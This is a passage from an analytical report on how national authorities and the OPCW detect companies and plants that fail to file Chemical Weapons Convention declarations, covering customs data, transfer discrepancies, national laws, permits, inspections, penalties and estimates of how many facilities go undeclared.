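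1. The importer finds the product and its customs code on the list, which includes insecticides such as transfluthrin.
2. It obtains the agency's approval.
3. The importer or its broker fills in the electronic declaration in ASYCUDA World, the customs software.
4. When someone enters a listed code, the software requires them to attach the approval.

The last step is weak because the software responds to the code and cannot check what is in the drums. An importer that enters an unlisted code, by mistake or on purpose, will not see the request for a permit. Even an honest importer may have to choose between codes, since the list gives two for a product containing 0.36 per cent hydroprene, another insecticide.

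Companies often request permits for more than they expect to need, to allow for errors in planning, and then import less. Adding up the permits would overestimate the trade, so an authority should use them to identify companies and get the quantities from customs or the companies.

India asks traders to report imports and exports after they take place. The *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, include Form 5.0 for companies that import or export Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals but do not produce them. On a second form, 5.1, companies list the chemical's trade name or systematic name, its entry in the schedules, and every import and export transaction of the calendar year. The transactions must add up to the totals reported on the same form.

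This level of detail makes the form easy to compare with customs data. If a trader lists four shipments and customs recorded five, the authority knows which one to ask about. Plant sites handling scheduled chemicals must file by 31 January, two months before India's deadline for declaring to the OPCW, which leaves some time for checks. A trader that doesn't file at all will still appear in the customs entries, as long as its shipments have the right codes.

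The Convention requires stricter documentation for exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to the few states outside the treaty. The OPCW Handbook includes a certificate on which each end user gives its name and address, states the quantity and intended use of the chemical, and promises not to resell it. The recipient government then certifies the transfer. A similar form for ordinary imports would show who will use the chemical, which a customs entry usually does not, but it would burden many companies that have nothing to declare.

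### When two countries' figures disagree

Each OPCW member state reports how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it exported to and imported from every other country. The OPCW's Secretariat then compares the exporter's and importer's figures, a check that no single national authority could carry out. If one state reports an export that the other doesn't report as an import, or the quantities differ by more than a set amount, the result is a transfer discrepancy.

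The Secretariat pursues a gap between two states' reported quantities when it exceeds the chemical's declaration threshold, for example 1 tonne for a Schedule 2 part B chemical or 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical. It sends each state a letter listing that state's discrepancies, with the CAS number, the two countries and both quantities. If one state reported nothing, its quantity is blank.

For most of the larger chemical transfers between member states, the states' declarations do not match. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 1,613 transfers between member states in the declarations for 2023. Of these, 807 were above the threshold, and 567 of those (70 per cent), involving 89 states, showed discrepancies. The figures for 2019 were almost the same, with 581 discrepancies among 817 transfers, according to *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022)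 by the Stimson Center, a security think tank in Washington.

The figures for Schedule 1 chemicals are very different. States declared 29 transfers for 2023, and in 28 cases both the sender and the recipient had notified and declared the transfer. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because there are far fewer Schedule 1 transfers and governments watch them closely. But it suggests that matching works much better when both states report each transfer separately than when they report only annual totals.

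The OPCW Handbook and the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) describe many causes of discrepancies, most of which do not involve a company that failed to file, so the 567 discrepancies are not a count of missing companies.

| Cause | How the gap arises | What an authority is likely to find |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | A state reports 15,000 kg as 15,000 tonnes | A clerical error |
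| Shipment over the new year | Goods leave in December and arrive in January, so the two states report them in different years | Two correct declarations |
| Different concentration limits | One state counts mixtures above 10 per cent and reports 25.8 tonnes, while the other counts only those above 30 per cent and reports 21 | A difference in national rules |
| Limits applied to each company | Small exporters stay below their country's limit, so it reports 1.2 tonnes while the importing state reports 2.6 | Traders that their own country did not ask to report |
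| Free zone | A trader moves a chemical through a port without ordinary customs clearance | A trader the authority may not know |
| Missed company | A new trader doesn't know the rule, or an old one forgets after a change of staff | A non-declarer |

Drafting errors are among the most frequent causes of discrepancies, according to the guidance, and misidentified chemicals are a common cause, according to the Handbook. The discrepancy rate is therefore a poor measure of how many companies have failed to declare. It is unknown how many non-declarers these letters have helped to find.

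Some mistakes leave recognisable patterns. The CAS numbers of phosphorus oxychloride (10025-87-3) and sulfur monochloride (10025-67-9) begin with the same five digits, so a typing error can produce two discrepancies of the same size, one for each chemical. If one country reports exporting 60 tonnes of a chemical to a state, another reports importing 60 tonnes from it, and the state itself reported neither, a trader may have shipped the chemical through a free zone there. The state's customs authority may have no record of the shipment.

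When the authority can't explain the gap from its own files, the Handbook advises it to check customs or licensing data, and then ask companies that trade in the chemical to recheck their figures, including those that traded in it recently but did not declare this year. The authority can also contact the other country. Some governments cannot legally share company data, but they may be able to give the port of entry or the approximate date. Some have offered to ask their exporter to have its customer contact the authority. If the gap is still unexplained, the Handbook suggests more outreach, such as through chambers of commerce in industries that might use the chemical.

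### Tracing a missing 15 tonnes

In a hypothetical case, state A declares that it exported 40 tonnes of a flame retardant (CAS 41203-81-0) to state B in 2025, but state B declares that it imported 25 tonnes from A. The chemical is in part B of Schedule 2, where the limit for a discrepancy is one tonne. The 15-tonne gap exceeds that limit, so the Secretariat writes to both states.

B's authority first checks its own records. Its 25-tonne total comes from two companies, which reported 16 and 9 tonnes, and the forms add up correctly. Customs recorded no shipments of the chemical from A in the first weeks of January 2026, so the gap probably isn't due to shipments that left A in 2025 and arrived in the new year. The authority then asks customs for every 2025 entry from A under code 2931.47. The entries total 40 tonnes, and three of them, for 5 tonnes each, name a trading company that has never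 filed a declaration.

The trader says it had never heard of the Convention. Its invoices show it sold 11 tonnes to a textile mill and the other 4 tonnes to eight workshops, none of which bought more than 600 kg. The trader must report its imports to the authority, because B needs them for its national total. If treating the cloth counts as processing, the mill must declare its plant, because it used more than one tonne, and the OPCW may inspect it, because it used more than ten. The workshops are below the one-tonne threshold. B corrects its import figure to 40 tonnes, and its authority asks the trader and the mill about earlier years.

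In this case the chemical was easy to find because the trader used the right code. If the trader had used a code for mixtures, the entries under 2931.47 would have totalled only 25 tonnes and seemed to confirm B's original figure. The authority would then have needed A's help or a wider search of the customs descriptions to find the shipments.

If the chemical had been on Schedule 3, the Secretariat would not have pursued the gap, because 15 tonnes is below the 30-tonne limit. In an example from the OPCW guidance, a state corrects an error and reduces a 35-tonne Schedule 3 gap to 15 tonnes. The remaining 15 tonnes are unexplained, but the Secretariat no longer counts them as a discrepancy. A national authority could still investigate such a gap in its own customs data.

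The comparison also depends on somebody in A having filed. If the exporter of the 15 tonnes had failed to report them, and A had not checked its own customs records, both states would have declared 25 tonnes and no letter would have gone out. Two companies can therefore hide a sale more easily if neither files, so each authority has good reason to check customs entries even when it has no discrepancies to explain.

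The process is also slow. Many states miss the March deadline for reporting the previous year's trade. In 2024, only 76 of the 102 states that submitted declarations of past activities did so on time. A shipment that arrived in January 2025 might not show up as a discrepancy until well over a year later. By then the trader may have closed, and its customers may have used the chemical. An authority with monthly customs data could have contacted the trader within weeks.

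### Plants that never appear in trade data

National authorities can use trade data to find importers, exporters and, through their invoices, the customers they supply. They cannot use it to find a plant that makes a chemical from local materials and uses it on site or sells it within the country, because nothing crosses a border. Many OCPFs are probably in this position. At the end of 2024, OCPFs accounted for 4,617 of the 5,502 declarable facilities on record at the OPCW, or 84 per cent.

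The OPCW's comparison would miss an OCPF even if the plant exported everything it made, because states report trade only in scheduled chemicals. The Secretariat has no figures for the solvents, esters and other unlisted chemicals that these plants produce. For Schedule 3, a discrepancy can reveal an importer that failed to report its trade, but an importer that only uses the chemical does not have to declare its plant. Buying and using a Schedule 2 chemical can be enough to require a declaration, so the letters are most useful for finding plants that handle these chemicals, though states declared only 457 Schedule 2 facilities.

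National customs data can still provide some leads on OCPFs. A company that exports 300 tonnes a year of an unlisted organic chemical either makes it or buys it from a producer, and the authority can ask which. Large imports of raw materials may also point to a plant that turns them into something else. These searches would produce many false leads, because the codes for organic chemicals cover so much ordinary trade. They would also work only for plants with foreign customers or suppliers.

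Customs would have no record of the perfume-ester firm if it bought its alcohols and acids from a domestic supplier and sold all 230 tonnes of esters to a soap factory in the next town. The authority would have to find it through an environmental permit, a product register or the soap factory's list of suppliers.

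## Legal powers, inspections and penalties for companies that did not file

The soap factory has little reason to show the authority its list of suppliers. It does not have to file a declaration itself, and most businesses prefer to keep such lists from competitors. If the factory refuses, the authority cannot follow that lead further unless the law gives it a right to the information.

The Convention leaves each member state to create such rights in its own law. *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) compares how more than a dozen states had done so. It describes the law as of 2000, so Denmark, Finland, Japan and South Africa, among others, may have changed theirs since. Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* is still in force, and the latest version on the Federal Register of Legislation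 dates from October 2024.

### How the laws make companies report

According to Tanzman and Kellman, most states chose the simplest option, which was to authorise an agency to collect information by whatever means it thought appropriate. Others wrote more specific duties into law. These approaches differ in how much they help with a company the authority has never heard of.

| Design | Example | How it helps with an unknown company | Weak point |
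|---|---|---|---|
| General duty to report | Australia, for unlisted organic chemicals | The company breaks the law when it misses the deadline, even if the authority doesn't know it exists | A company that has never heard of the duty does nothing |
| Written demand to any person | New Zealand | Customers and suppliers have to answer questions about it | The authority needs the name of somebody to ask |
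| Compulsory questionnaire | Denmark | Every company on the mailing list has to answer | A company missing from the list gets no form |
| Right to other agencies' data | Finland | The authority can search official records without the company's help | The records may not give the chemical or the quantity |
| Permit or registration | Japan, Australia, South Africa | A company working without a permit is easier to spot | Honest companies bear the paperwork |

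Under Australia's general duty, the operator of a site that exceeded the threshold for unlisted organic chemicals in the previous year must notify the minister. Failing to do so without a reasonable excuse can lead to a year in prison. The perfume firm, with its 230 tonnes, would be in breach from the day it missed the deadline, but it might not find out until an inspector visited.

In Britain, section 23 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* lets the minister make regulations requiring everyone who fits a description to identify themselves, including companies the authority doesn't know about. The description must cover people from whom the minister is likely to want information, and the minister must publicise the regulations. The 1996 Chemical Weapons (Notification) Regulations probably rest on this power. A company still has to hear about the regulations, but identifying itself takes much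 less work than filling in a declaration, and it gives the authority a name for its candidate list.

Written demands are more useful for following up a lead. In New Zealand, the Secretary of Foreign Affairs and Trade could require any person to give information for the country's declarations. Britain and Ireland have similar powers but apply slightly different tests. The British minister needs reasonable cause to believe that work under the Convention requires the information. Ireland's authority must believe on reasonable grounds that the person has information or documents relevant to enforcing the Irish Statute Book's *Chemical Weapons Act, 1997* (1997). The Australian test looks easier to meet, because the head of the authority only has to think that the person can give information relevant to a declaration.

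In all four countries, the authority can demand information from somebody who owes no declaration. It could therefore make a soap factory name its suppliers, or make a chemical trader list everyone who bought a flame retardant. Australia's authority can also demand specific documents, such as invoices, which are harder to get wrong than a total written from memory.

Denmark's trade and industry agency sent questionnaires to the enterprises that the rules affected, so it had to identify them beforehand. In Australia, ASNO surveyed widely. It has contacted over 3,000 companies and organisations since 1995, and about 150 have had relevant facilities, according to its *Status of CWC implementation in Australia*. This 5 per cent share matches the US figures for 2006. The survey began two years before the Convention took effect, so many of the 150 were probably declaring for the first time rather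 than after missing a deadline.

Finland gave its national authority the right to obtain the information it needed for supervision from other authorities. This removes a legal obstacle to merging lists, but the authority still has to match companies, sites and substances across them. The right may also be easier to use for one suspicious company than for a whole tax register, because the authority would have to argue that it needed every entry. Sweden avoided some of this matching by slightly widening its existing controls on hazardous chemical products and using them to supply the data for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 declarations.

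### Why permits make a missing company easier to spot

A company declares past activity after the year has ended, but it needs a permit before it starts. In Australia, the operator of a site needs a permit for any year in which the site is likely to exceed the Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 threshold and, with a few exceptions for small amounts, to handle any Schedule 1 chemical. If an inspector finds a textile mill using a Schedule 2 flame retardant without a permit in February, the authority can act without waiting for the year's total, but it has to show that the mill was likely to use more than a tonne that year.

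Tanzman and Kellman write that one advantage of permits is that they help identify facilities that must report. They help partly because other people can check them. A supplier could ask to see the mill's permit before delivering a second tonne, and customs could ask for it at the border. Similarly, if a law required a licence to run a large AI cluster, a power company could ask for it before connecting the site.

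Permits also create a record when a company leaves the system. An Australian operator that held a permit this year but will not hold one next year must notify the minister, so the authority knows why the company has stopped filing.

Regulators can also check import permits against facility permits. In 2021–22 ASNO issued 66 permits to import Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, and ten permits for facilities handling those chemicals were in effect at the end of the year. Traders and users below the thresholds probably account for most of the difference. But with only 66 import permits, a staff member could phone every importer that has no facility permit and ask where the chemical went.

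The permit system would not cover the perfume firm, because Australia requires no permit for unlisted organic chemicals. Sites that produce them only have to notify the minister of the previous year's production. A permit system also cannot detect a company that never applies, so someone must still compare the permits with other records.

The burden on companies depends on how much information the authority requests. In Australia, applicants for a permit fill in a form, and if they don't provide any further information the authority requests in time, the law treats the application as withdrawn. Permit holders must keep records and submit reports, and failing to do so can lead to two years in prison. They can also lose the permit if they break its conditions. By 2016, Australia had reduced the burden by making some renewals automatic.

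A British licence for Schedule 1 chemicals is much more demanding. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*, the national authority and defence scientists visit the applicant, interview staff and look over the laboratory. A police counter-terrorism adviser reviews security. The licence states how much of each chemical the site may hold, and the holder must send in its records within 14 days of the licence expiring.

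This is manageable for the 11 organisations that received such licences in 2024, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). It would waste everyone's time if applied to the 69 that declared unlisted organic chemicals, and even more so if applied to thousands of candidates, most of which have nothing to declare. Registration is a less burdensome compromise. South Africa required anyone who possessed controlled goods, or was in charge of an activity involving them, to register with a government council and then make declarations.

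### Entering a site that has declared nothing

An inspector usually has more power at a declared site than at an undeclared one. In Australia, the original text of the law in the Federal Register of Legislation gives inspectors four main ways to enter a site.

| Type of visit | Sites it covers | What inspectors need | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| National compliance inspection | Sites with a permit or notification | Consent or a warrant | Warrant lasts up to 7 days |
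| Search for evidence of an offence | Any premises | Reasonable grounds for suspicion, and consent or a warrant | Warrant lasts up to 7 days |
| Routine OPCW inspection | Declared sites | Consent or a warrant | 96 hours for Schedule 2; 24 hours for Schedule 3 and OCPFs |
| Challenge inspection | Any premises the minister designates after a request under the Convention | Consent or a warrant | 84 hours |

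The authority ordinarily uses compliance inspections, but it appears unable to use them on a company that has never filed, because the Act limits them to "declared" facilities, which it defines as those covered by a permit or notification. To visit any other site, the authority needs the occupier's consent or has to treat the visit as a search for evidence of an offence.

A national inspector can get a warrant for such a search by persuading a magistrate, on oath, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the evidence is on the premises or will be within 72 hours. The warrant must name the offence, describe the premises and list the kinds of evidence. In an urgent case the inspector can apply by telephone, but the warrant then lasts only 48 hours. Inspectors must normally announce themselves and give people a chance to let them in, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the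 search. They may use reasonable force.

Failing to notify is an offence, so the perfume firm's production log could be evidence. It is harder to show grounds for suspicion before anyone has seen the log. An unanswered letter probably isn't enough, since companies ignore letters for many reasons. Invoices from the soap factory for 230 tonnes of esters probably would be enough if they showed that the firm made the esters itself. An authority would therefore be wise to write to the firm first, then send it a written demand, then send a demand to its customers, and then apply for a warrant.

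A company that didn't know about the rule may have an excuse for missing the deadline, but it can hardly claim ignorance after receiving a notice that explains the duty. If it then fails to answer the notice, it commits a separate offence, which is much easier to prove than how many tonnes of a chemical the company handled.

### What inspectors would check

In a compliance inspection, Australian inspectors can search the site, examine and copy documents, take samples, measure things and operate equipment. In a search for evidence they can also seize what they find, take photographs and secure computers for up to 24 hours until an expert arrives. They must normally return seized items within 60 days unless a case has begun or a court lets them keep the items longer.

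To decide whether a company should have filed a declaration, an inspector mainly needs to know how much of a chemical it made or used in a year. The obvious place to start is the production log. Because the company wrote the log itself, it is useful to check it against purchase records, which the supplier also has.

Suppose the perfume firm makes only benzyl acetate, an ester with a jasmine scent, from benzyl alcohol and acetic acid. Its log shows 180 tonnes for the year, which is below the threshold. Each tonne of the ester needs about 0.72 tonnes of benzyl alcohol, so the firm would have needed about 130 tonnes. The supplier's invoices show that it bought 170 tonnes, enough for 236 tonnes of ester. If the firm used all of the alcohol and wasted a tenth of it, it would have made about 212 tonnes of ester, still above the threshold. The firm may have a good explanation, such as 40 tonnes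 of alcohol still in storage, which an inspector can check by looking in the tanks.

Sales records give a third figure, and equipment capacity gives a rough upper limit on output. A reactor that yields four tonnes a batch needs 58 batches to make 230 tonnes, so the inspector can compare the log with shift records. Samples can show that a drum labelled only with a brand name contains a Schedule 2 chemical, or that a tank holds something the company never mentioned, but they cannot show how many tonnes the plant made last year.

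### Late filers and unknown sites

Published cases are easier to find for companies that file late than for companies the authority didn't know about. In 2021–22 ASNO inspected a Schedule 2 processing site in Melbourne because the site had repeatedly missed legal reporting deadlines. It has reported on time since. ASNO was able to use its ordinary compliance power because the site was already in its system, and ASNO mentions no fine or prosecution.

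The Melbourne inspection shows that a visit can work on a known company that is careless about dates, but it provides no evidence about how well an authority can find an unknown company. In the same year, ASNO made outreach visits to 18 facilities, but it doesn't say whether any had been missing from its records.

British publications also give no example of action against a company that failed to file. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero gives three examples of past prosecutions under the Chemical Weapons Act and other laws. One man went to prison over a ricin plot in 2015, a 2010 case was the first for producing a chemical weapon, and in 2007 a company or individual paid a penalty for exporting without a licence. None concerns a missing declaration. The department's report on 2024 covers declarations, inspections and licences, but describes no action for failing to file.

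This silence may mean that the authorities found few such companies, or that they settled the cases by telephone.

### What OPCW inspectors can do

Routine OPCW inspections go only to declared sites, so they are little help in finding a company that never filed. Britain received ten of these inspections in 2024, including six at producers of unlisted organic chemicals.

The OPCW has procedures for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. In February 2013 its Executive Council, which consists of member states, called for "transparent, prompt, and consistent" handling of Schedule 1 facilities and activities that states had not declared. It asked for a procedure for "such cases in the future", which suggests that at least one case had already occurred.

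The OPCW's *Technical Secretariat's Procedure for Handling Cases of Previously Undeclared Schedule 1 Facilities* (2013) starts when a government reports such a site on its own territory. The Secretariat then:

1. asks the government about the chemical, the quantity, the dates and the purpose;
2. assesses whether the Schedule 1 rules apply, with a visit if the government requests one;
3. finishes these steps within 30 days of first hearing about the site;
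4. if the rules do apply, requests the missing declarations and prepares an inspection as a priority.

If the activity falls under the Convention but doesn't meet the requirements for Schedule 1 facilities, the Director-General reports to the Council and asks it what to do. The procedure is quick once it begins, but it doesn't include finding the site. The government has to do that and be willing to tell the OPCW.

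A second document, the OPCW's *Technical Secretariat's Procedure for Handling Cases of Schedule 1 Activities Not Yet Declared* (2013), covers undeclared work that inspectors discover at a declared Schedule 1 facility. If the work is missing from the declaration of past activities, they record it as an issue requiring further attention and ask the state to amend the declaration. If it is missing only from the declaration of planned activities, they ask the state to declare it. The inspection file stays open until the declaration arrives.

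Some of these omissions are innocent. For example, the Convention doesn't require states to report extra work at Schedule 1 facilities if they planned it after submitting that year's advance declaration, although the OPCW encourages them to. The Convention also provides for monitoring instruments at these sites, but as of 2013 none of the declared facilities had them, so the Secretariat depended on declarations and visits.

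Neither procedure covers the textile mill or the perfume firm, because neither company handles Schedule 1 chemicals. The remaining international tool for any undeclared site is a challenge inspection, which another member state has to request. Under the Australian rules, inspectors have wider powers in a challenge inspection than in a routine one. They can question staff and monitor non-personal vehicles leaving the site. The requesting state can send an observer, but the occupier can have the observer excluded from all or part of the site.

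A state with milder doubts can ask Australia for clarification instead. Under this procedure, the Australian authority can hand over documents, inspect the premises itself or arrange a joint inspection with the other country, but only if the occupier consents. A foreign government is unlikely to use these tools because a perfume firm failed to file a declaration. They make more sense when it suspects a weapons programme or thinks the host government is protecting the site.

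### Penalties for intent and negligence

Tanzman and Kellman considered a duty to report without a penalty little more than a request, and they expected insufficient compliance with it. They added that a penalty only helps if the government is willing to spend money on enforcement. In 2000, the states they compared differed over whether a company could be penalized only if it had acted knowingly.

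| State | Fault that the law punished | Maximum penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Intentional or reckless | 1 year in prison |
| New Zealand | Intentional or reckless | 1 year in prison or a fine of NZ$100,000 |
| United Kingdom | Intentional or reckless | Fine up to the statutory maximum |
| Germany | Negligence was enough | Administrative fine of 100,000 marks |
| Switzerland | Intentional | Prison or a fine of 1 million francs |
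| Switzerland | Negligent | 6 months in prison or a fine of 100,000 francs |

Canada had the widest range of penalties, from a fine of up to $5,000 or 18 months in prison in a minor case to $500,000 or five years in a serious one.

The table simplifies the British position. Section 21 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* applies when the minister suspects an offence. Under it, a person who ignores a demand for information without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, and the section doesn't mention intent or recklessness. Australia's 1994 Act originally punished anyone who "intentionally or recklessly" ignored a written demand, but those words were no longer in the relevant section by 2016, according to the version in the Federal Register of Legislation. In Australia, a defendant who claims a reasonable excuse now has to produce some evidence of it. The country's general Criminal Code also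 applies, so the change in wording may matter less in court than it appears to.

The standard of fault matters because many companies that fail to declare probably don't know they have to. A law that punishes only intentional or reckless failure doesn't penalize a perfume firm that is unaware of its duty, which seems fair, but it gives the firm little reason to check. Under the German rule, a chemical company that never looked into its duties could be fined. This gives companies more reason to check, although a firm that discovers an old mistake then has more to lose by admitting it.

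Companies can also face penalties for what their staff do, and managers can be penalised personally. In Australia, an employee's knowledge can count as the company's own, and the company is responsible for the employee's conduct unless it took reasonable precautions. In Britain, a director or manager can be guilty along with the company if the offence resulted from that person's neglect.

### Would leniency bring in more companies?

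A company that discovers it should have filed for the past five years must decide whether to tell the authority. Suppose it expects a fine of 100,000 marks if the authority finds out, and thinks the chance of that is one in twenty. Staying quiet then costs it 5,000 marks on average, so if it cares only about money, it will come forward only if it expects to pay less than that. The authority can encourage companies to come forward by reducing the penalty for those that do or by making discovery more likely.

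Prosecution mainly deters other companies from failing to file, and only if they hear about it. It is also slow and expensive for a small authority. Promising leniency costs very little, and a company that comes forward saves the authority the work of finding it. However, companies may put off filing if they expect forgiveness later, and those that paid for staff and record-keeping to file on time may resent the leniency. Leniency is also unlikely to attract a company hiding work on a weapon, because the penalty for not filing is a small part of what it risks.

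An authority could limit the delay by offering leniency only until it sends the company a written demand. It could also require the company to supply the missing declarations for earlier years to qualify for leniency, because states that discover an old plant often declare it only for the latest year.

The available comparisons don't show whether reducing penalties for companies that come forward would work better than prosecution. Tanzman and Kellman discuss fines, prison and the refusal of permits, but not reduced penalties for volunteers. The Australian sections on notification and written demands don't provide for them either, though a prosecutor may choose not to bring a case. The Melbourne site began reporting on time after an inspection, and ASNO mentions no prosecution, but one late filer is weak evidence about companies that have never filed. An authority could learn more by announcing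 a period of leniency and counting first-time declarers before, during and after it.

### Confidentiality as a reason to file

Some companies may worry more about what their competitors could learn than about a fine. A declaration can reveal what a plant makes and roughly how much, and the authority may also ask for customers' names or details of a process. Tanzman and Kellman point out that small refinements in production can give a chemical company a significant advantage, and that a trade secret may lose legal protection once its owner gives it to someone with no duty to keep it secret. Some countries also have laws that require the government to publish information it holds, which gives companies a reason to withhold their figures if they expect them to become public.

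Governments could encourage companies to cooperate by protecting their confidential information. Companies could mark sensitive parts of a declaration and submit them separately, and the authority could send the OPCW only what the Convention requires. Within the authority, only staff who need the information would see it, and the authority would log everyone who received it. Before the government released anything a company had marked as confidential, the company could object and possibly appeal to a court. The authority could also run trial submissions, in which companies practise filling in the forms without disclosing more than they have to.

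Several states backed such promises with penalties for officials. In South Africa, anyone who broke the confidentiality rules faced up to ten years in prison. In Britain the maximum was two years, while a company that failed to supply information faced only a fine. Britain still tells companies that UK and OPCW confidentiality agreements cover what they submit.

Tanzman and Kellman give no figures on whether companies file more readily where protection against leaks is stronger. Such protection probably matters most to companies that know they must file but are hesitating, since companies that have never heard of the Convention aren't worried about leaks from their national authority.

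Strict confidentiality can also hinder the search for other companies. German law allowed authorities to use the data only for the purpose for which they received it. If a supplier names the textile mill in its declaration, the national authority can probably contact the mill, because finding declarable plants is part of the same work. But it may not be allowed to give the mill's name to the tax office or the environmental regulator to ask what they know. A law that expressly permits such checks, and binds the other agency to the same secrecy, would let the authority follow the lead while keeping its promise of confidentiality to the supplier.

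## How many declarable plants are missed

Nobody knows how many plants owe a declaration under the Convention. The published figures count only plants that companies and states have declared, so they cannot be used to calculate what share is missing. An authority with 100 declared plants may have found every plant that owes a declaration, or it may have missed another 100.

### Which states file

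Sixty-six states with something to declare filed declarations on their 2025 activities by the 31 March 2026 deadline, and another six filed nil declarations, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). The other 121 of the Convention's 193 member states had sent nothing by then, though some will file later. The figures for earlier years include late filers.

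| Year of activity | States with something to declare | Of these, on time | Nil declarations | States that sent neither | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 85 | 57 | 11 | 97 | December 2020 |
| 2022 | 85 | 68 | 13 | 95 | December 2023 |
| 2023 | 88 | 68 | 14 | 91 | December 2024 |
| 2024 | 90 | 69 | 11 | 92 | March 2026 |
| 2025 | 66 | 66 | 6 | 121 | March 2026 |

Of the 90 states that declared activities for 2024, 21 filed after the deadline. Belgium, Iraq and Latvia were a day late. Turkmenistan filed in November 2025. Kuwait filed almost a year late, on 30 March 2026, and until then would have looked the same as a state with nothing to declare.

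All 66 states that declared activities on time for 2025 had also declared some for 2024. The other 24 states that had declared activities for 2024, including Denmark, Iran and Singapore, either missed the deadline or had nothing left to declare. Singapore, Ireland and Nigeria had told the OPCW that they expected difficulties.

States have become much more punctual. The number filing late fell from 48 for 2003 to eight for 2018, then rose to 28 for 2019, whose deadline came early in the pandemic. It was 20 for 2023, according to the OPCW. But a state can file on time and still leave out half its plants. The OPCW also counts a whole submission as on time if one part arrives before the deadline. It listed South Korea as punctual for 2022, although the country sent its Schedule 1 declaration on 14 March 2023 and the rest on 11 April. Uzbekistan's declaration for 2024 is dated 5 December 2024,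 before the year had ended.

### What a state's silence means

Nil declarations are voluntary, so the 92 states that sent nothing for 2024 may include some that met their obligations and some that did not. However, every state must submit an initial declaration when it joins the Convention, and the OPCW reports that only Tonga had not done so by the end of 2024.

Some states send nil declarations irregularly. Namibia sent one for 2022 and one for 2025 but does not appear on the list for 2024, probably because officials neglected to send one. Kazakhstan's gap is harder to explain, because its declaration for 2022 covered Schedule 3 plant sites and OCPFs, but by March 2026 it had filed nothing for 2024. The plants may have closed or fallen below the thresholds, or the authority may have failed to file.

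The OPCW's Secretariat asked nine states that had declared activities for 2021 but not for 2022, and eight that had declared them for 2022 but not for 2023, whether the activities were still declarable. Its reports do not include the states' answers.

A country that sends a nil declaration may still declare activities soon afterwards. Tunisia sent one for 2022, then declared activities for both 2024 and 2025. It may have started trading in a scheduled chemical, or its authority may have found trade it had previously missed.

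The check is better for plants that handle scheduled chemicals, because states must declare them both in advance and afterwards. According to the OPCW, 38 states expected to have declarable Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 plants in 2024, and all 38 appear on the later list of states that filed for that year. This comparison isn't possible for OCPFs, because states don't have to declare them in advance.

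A state can also file every year without declaring any plants. For 2022, the Philippines filed its national total for Schedule 3 chemicals but nothing on plant sites or OCPFs. It may have no plants above the thresholds, or its earlier list of OCPFs may not have needed an update. A country of more than 100 million people probably has some organic chemical production, but much of it could be exempt, such as ethanol from fermentation or the output of oil refineries.

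### Plants that authorities found late

The late discoveries described in the OPCW Handbook show that some plants have gone undeclared for years. The Handbook gives no total, so these cases can't be used to calculate how often plants are missed. They also include only plants that were eventually found, and those still missing may be smaller or better hidden.

An authority could estimate how many declarable plants it is missing by recording when each plant it finds first owed a declaration. Suppose, with invented figures, that it finds ten plants a year and that they are four years overdue on average. If this pattern is steady, about 40 overdue plants are missing from its records at any one time, because ten more become overdue each year and stay undiscovered for an average of four years. The true number would be higher, since the calculation leaves out plants that the authority never finds.

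Without such records, outsiders have to look for sudden jumps in national totals. These totals measure different things, and some can change for reasons unrelated to compliance.

| Series | What it counts | What the year refers to | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW filings | Member states | Year of the activity | A state starts or stops trading in a scheduled chemical |
| UK, unlisted organic chemicals | Organisations | Year of filing, for activity the year before | Mergers and closures |
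| UK, national totals | Organisations | Year of filing, for activity the year before | Small users start or stop buying a chemical |
| India, OCPFs | Facilities | Year of the activity | New factories and closures |

The number of British organisations reporting for the national totals rose from 193 in 2010 to 253 in 2011, according to the Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Annual Report for 2011 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2012). This was most of the rise between 2010 and 2012.

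A search for users of scheduled chemicals could explain it. Such a search would raise the number of organisations filing Schedule 2 declarations, which rose from 14 to 17 in the same year and reached 19 by 2013. It would have little effect on the number declaring unlisted organic chemicals, which fell from 106 to 98 and then to 93.

But the fall before it was also sudden, from 256 in 2007 to 200 in 2008. The 2008 figure covers activity in 2007, so the recession that followed is an unlikely cause. The authority was still sending out forms in 2007, according to the UK government, but had switched to an internet database by 2010, according to the Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Annual Report for 2010 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2011). Some small users may have dropped out of the data during the change and returned by 2011.

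India's figures are more suggestive of a backlog of undeclared plants. Its count of OCPFs rose by 85 in 2008, 64 in 2009 and 23 in 2010, and did not change in 2011, according to NACWC's *Declarations*. That is a 48 per cent increase in three years, which would be very fast for new construction alone. If all 172 additional facilities were already over the threshold in 2007, India had declared at most 68 per cent of its OCPFs that year. NACWC does not publish the facilities' start dates, so it is unclear how many of them were.

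The long decline in the number of British producers of unlisted organic chemicals is also hard to interpret, because the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero counts organisations, not plants. If one company buys another, the total can fall by one even though both plants still operate and are still declared. The authority could check whether each organisation that left the count had closed, merged, cut production or stopped filing, but it would need to use its confidential records.

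### Estimating the missing firms from two lists

A regulator can estimate how many firms are missing from every list by measuring the overlap between two lists compiled separately. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They tag and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch has tags.

Suppose an authority has checked two lists and kept only the firms that owe a declaration. In this invented example, list A has 120 of these firms, list B has 80, and 60 are on both.

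| | On list B | Not on list B |
|---|---|---|
| On list A | 60 | 60 |
| Not on list A | 20 | Unknown |

List A includes 60 of the 80 firms on list B, or 75 per cent. If list B is a fair sample of all the firms, list A should also include about 75 per cent of the total. Its 120 firms would then be three-quarters of 160. The usual formula gives the same result:

estimated total = firms on A × firms on B ÷ firms on both = 120 × 80 ÷ 60 = 160

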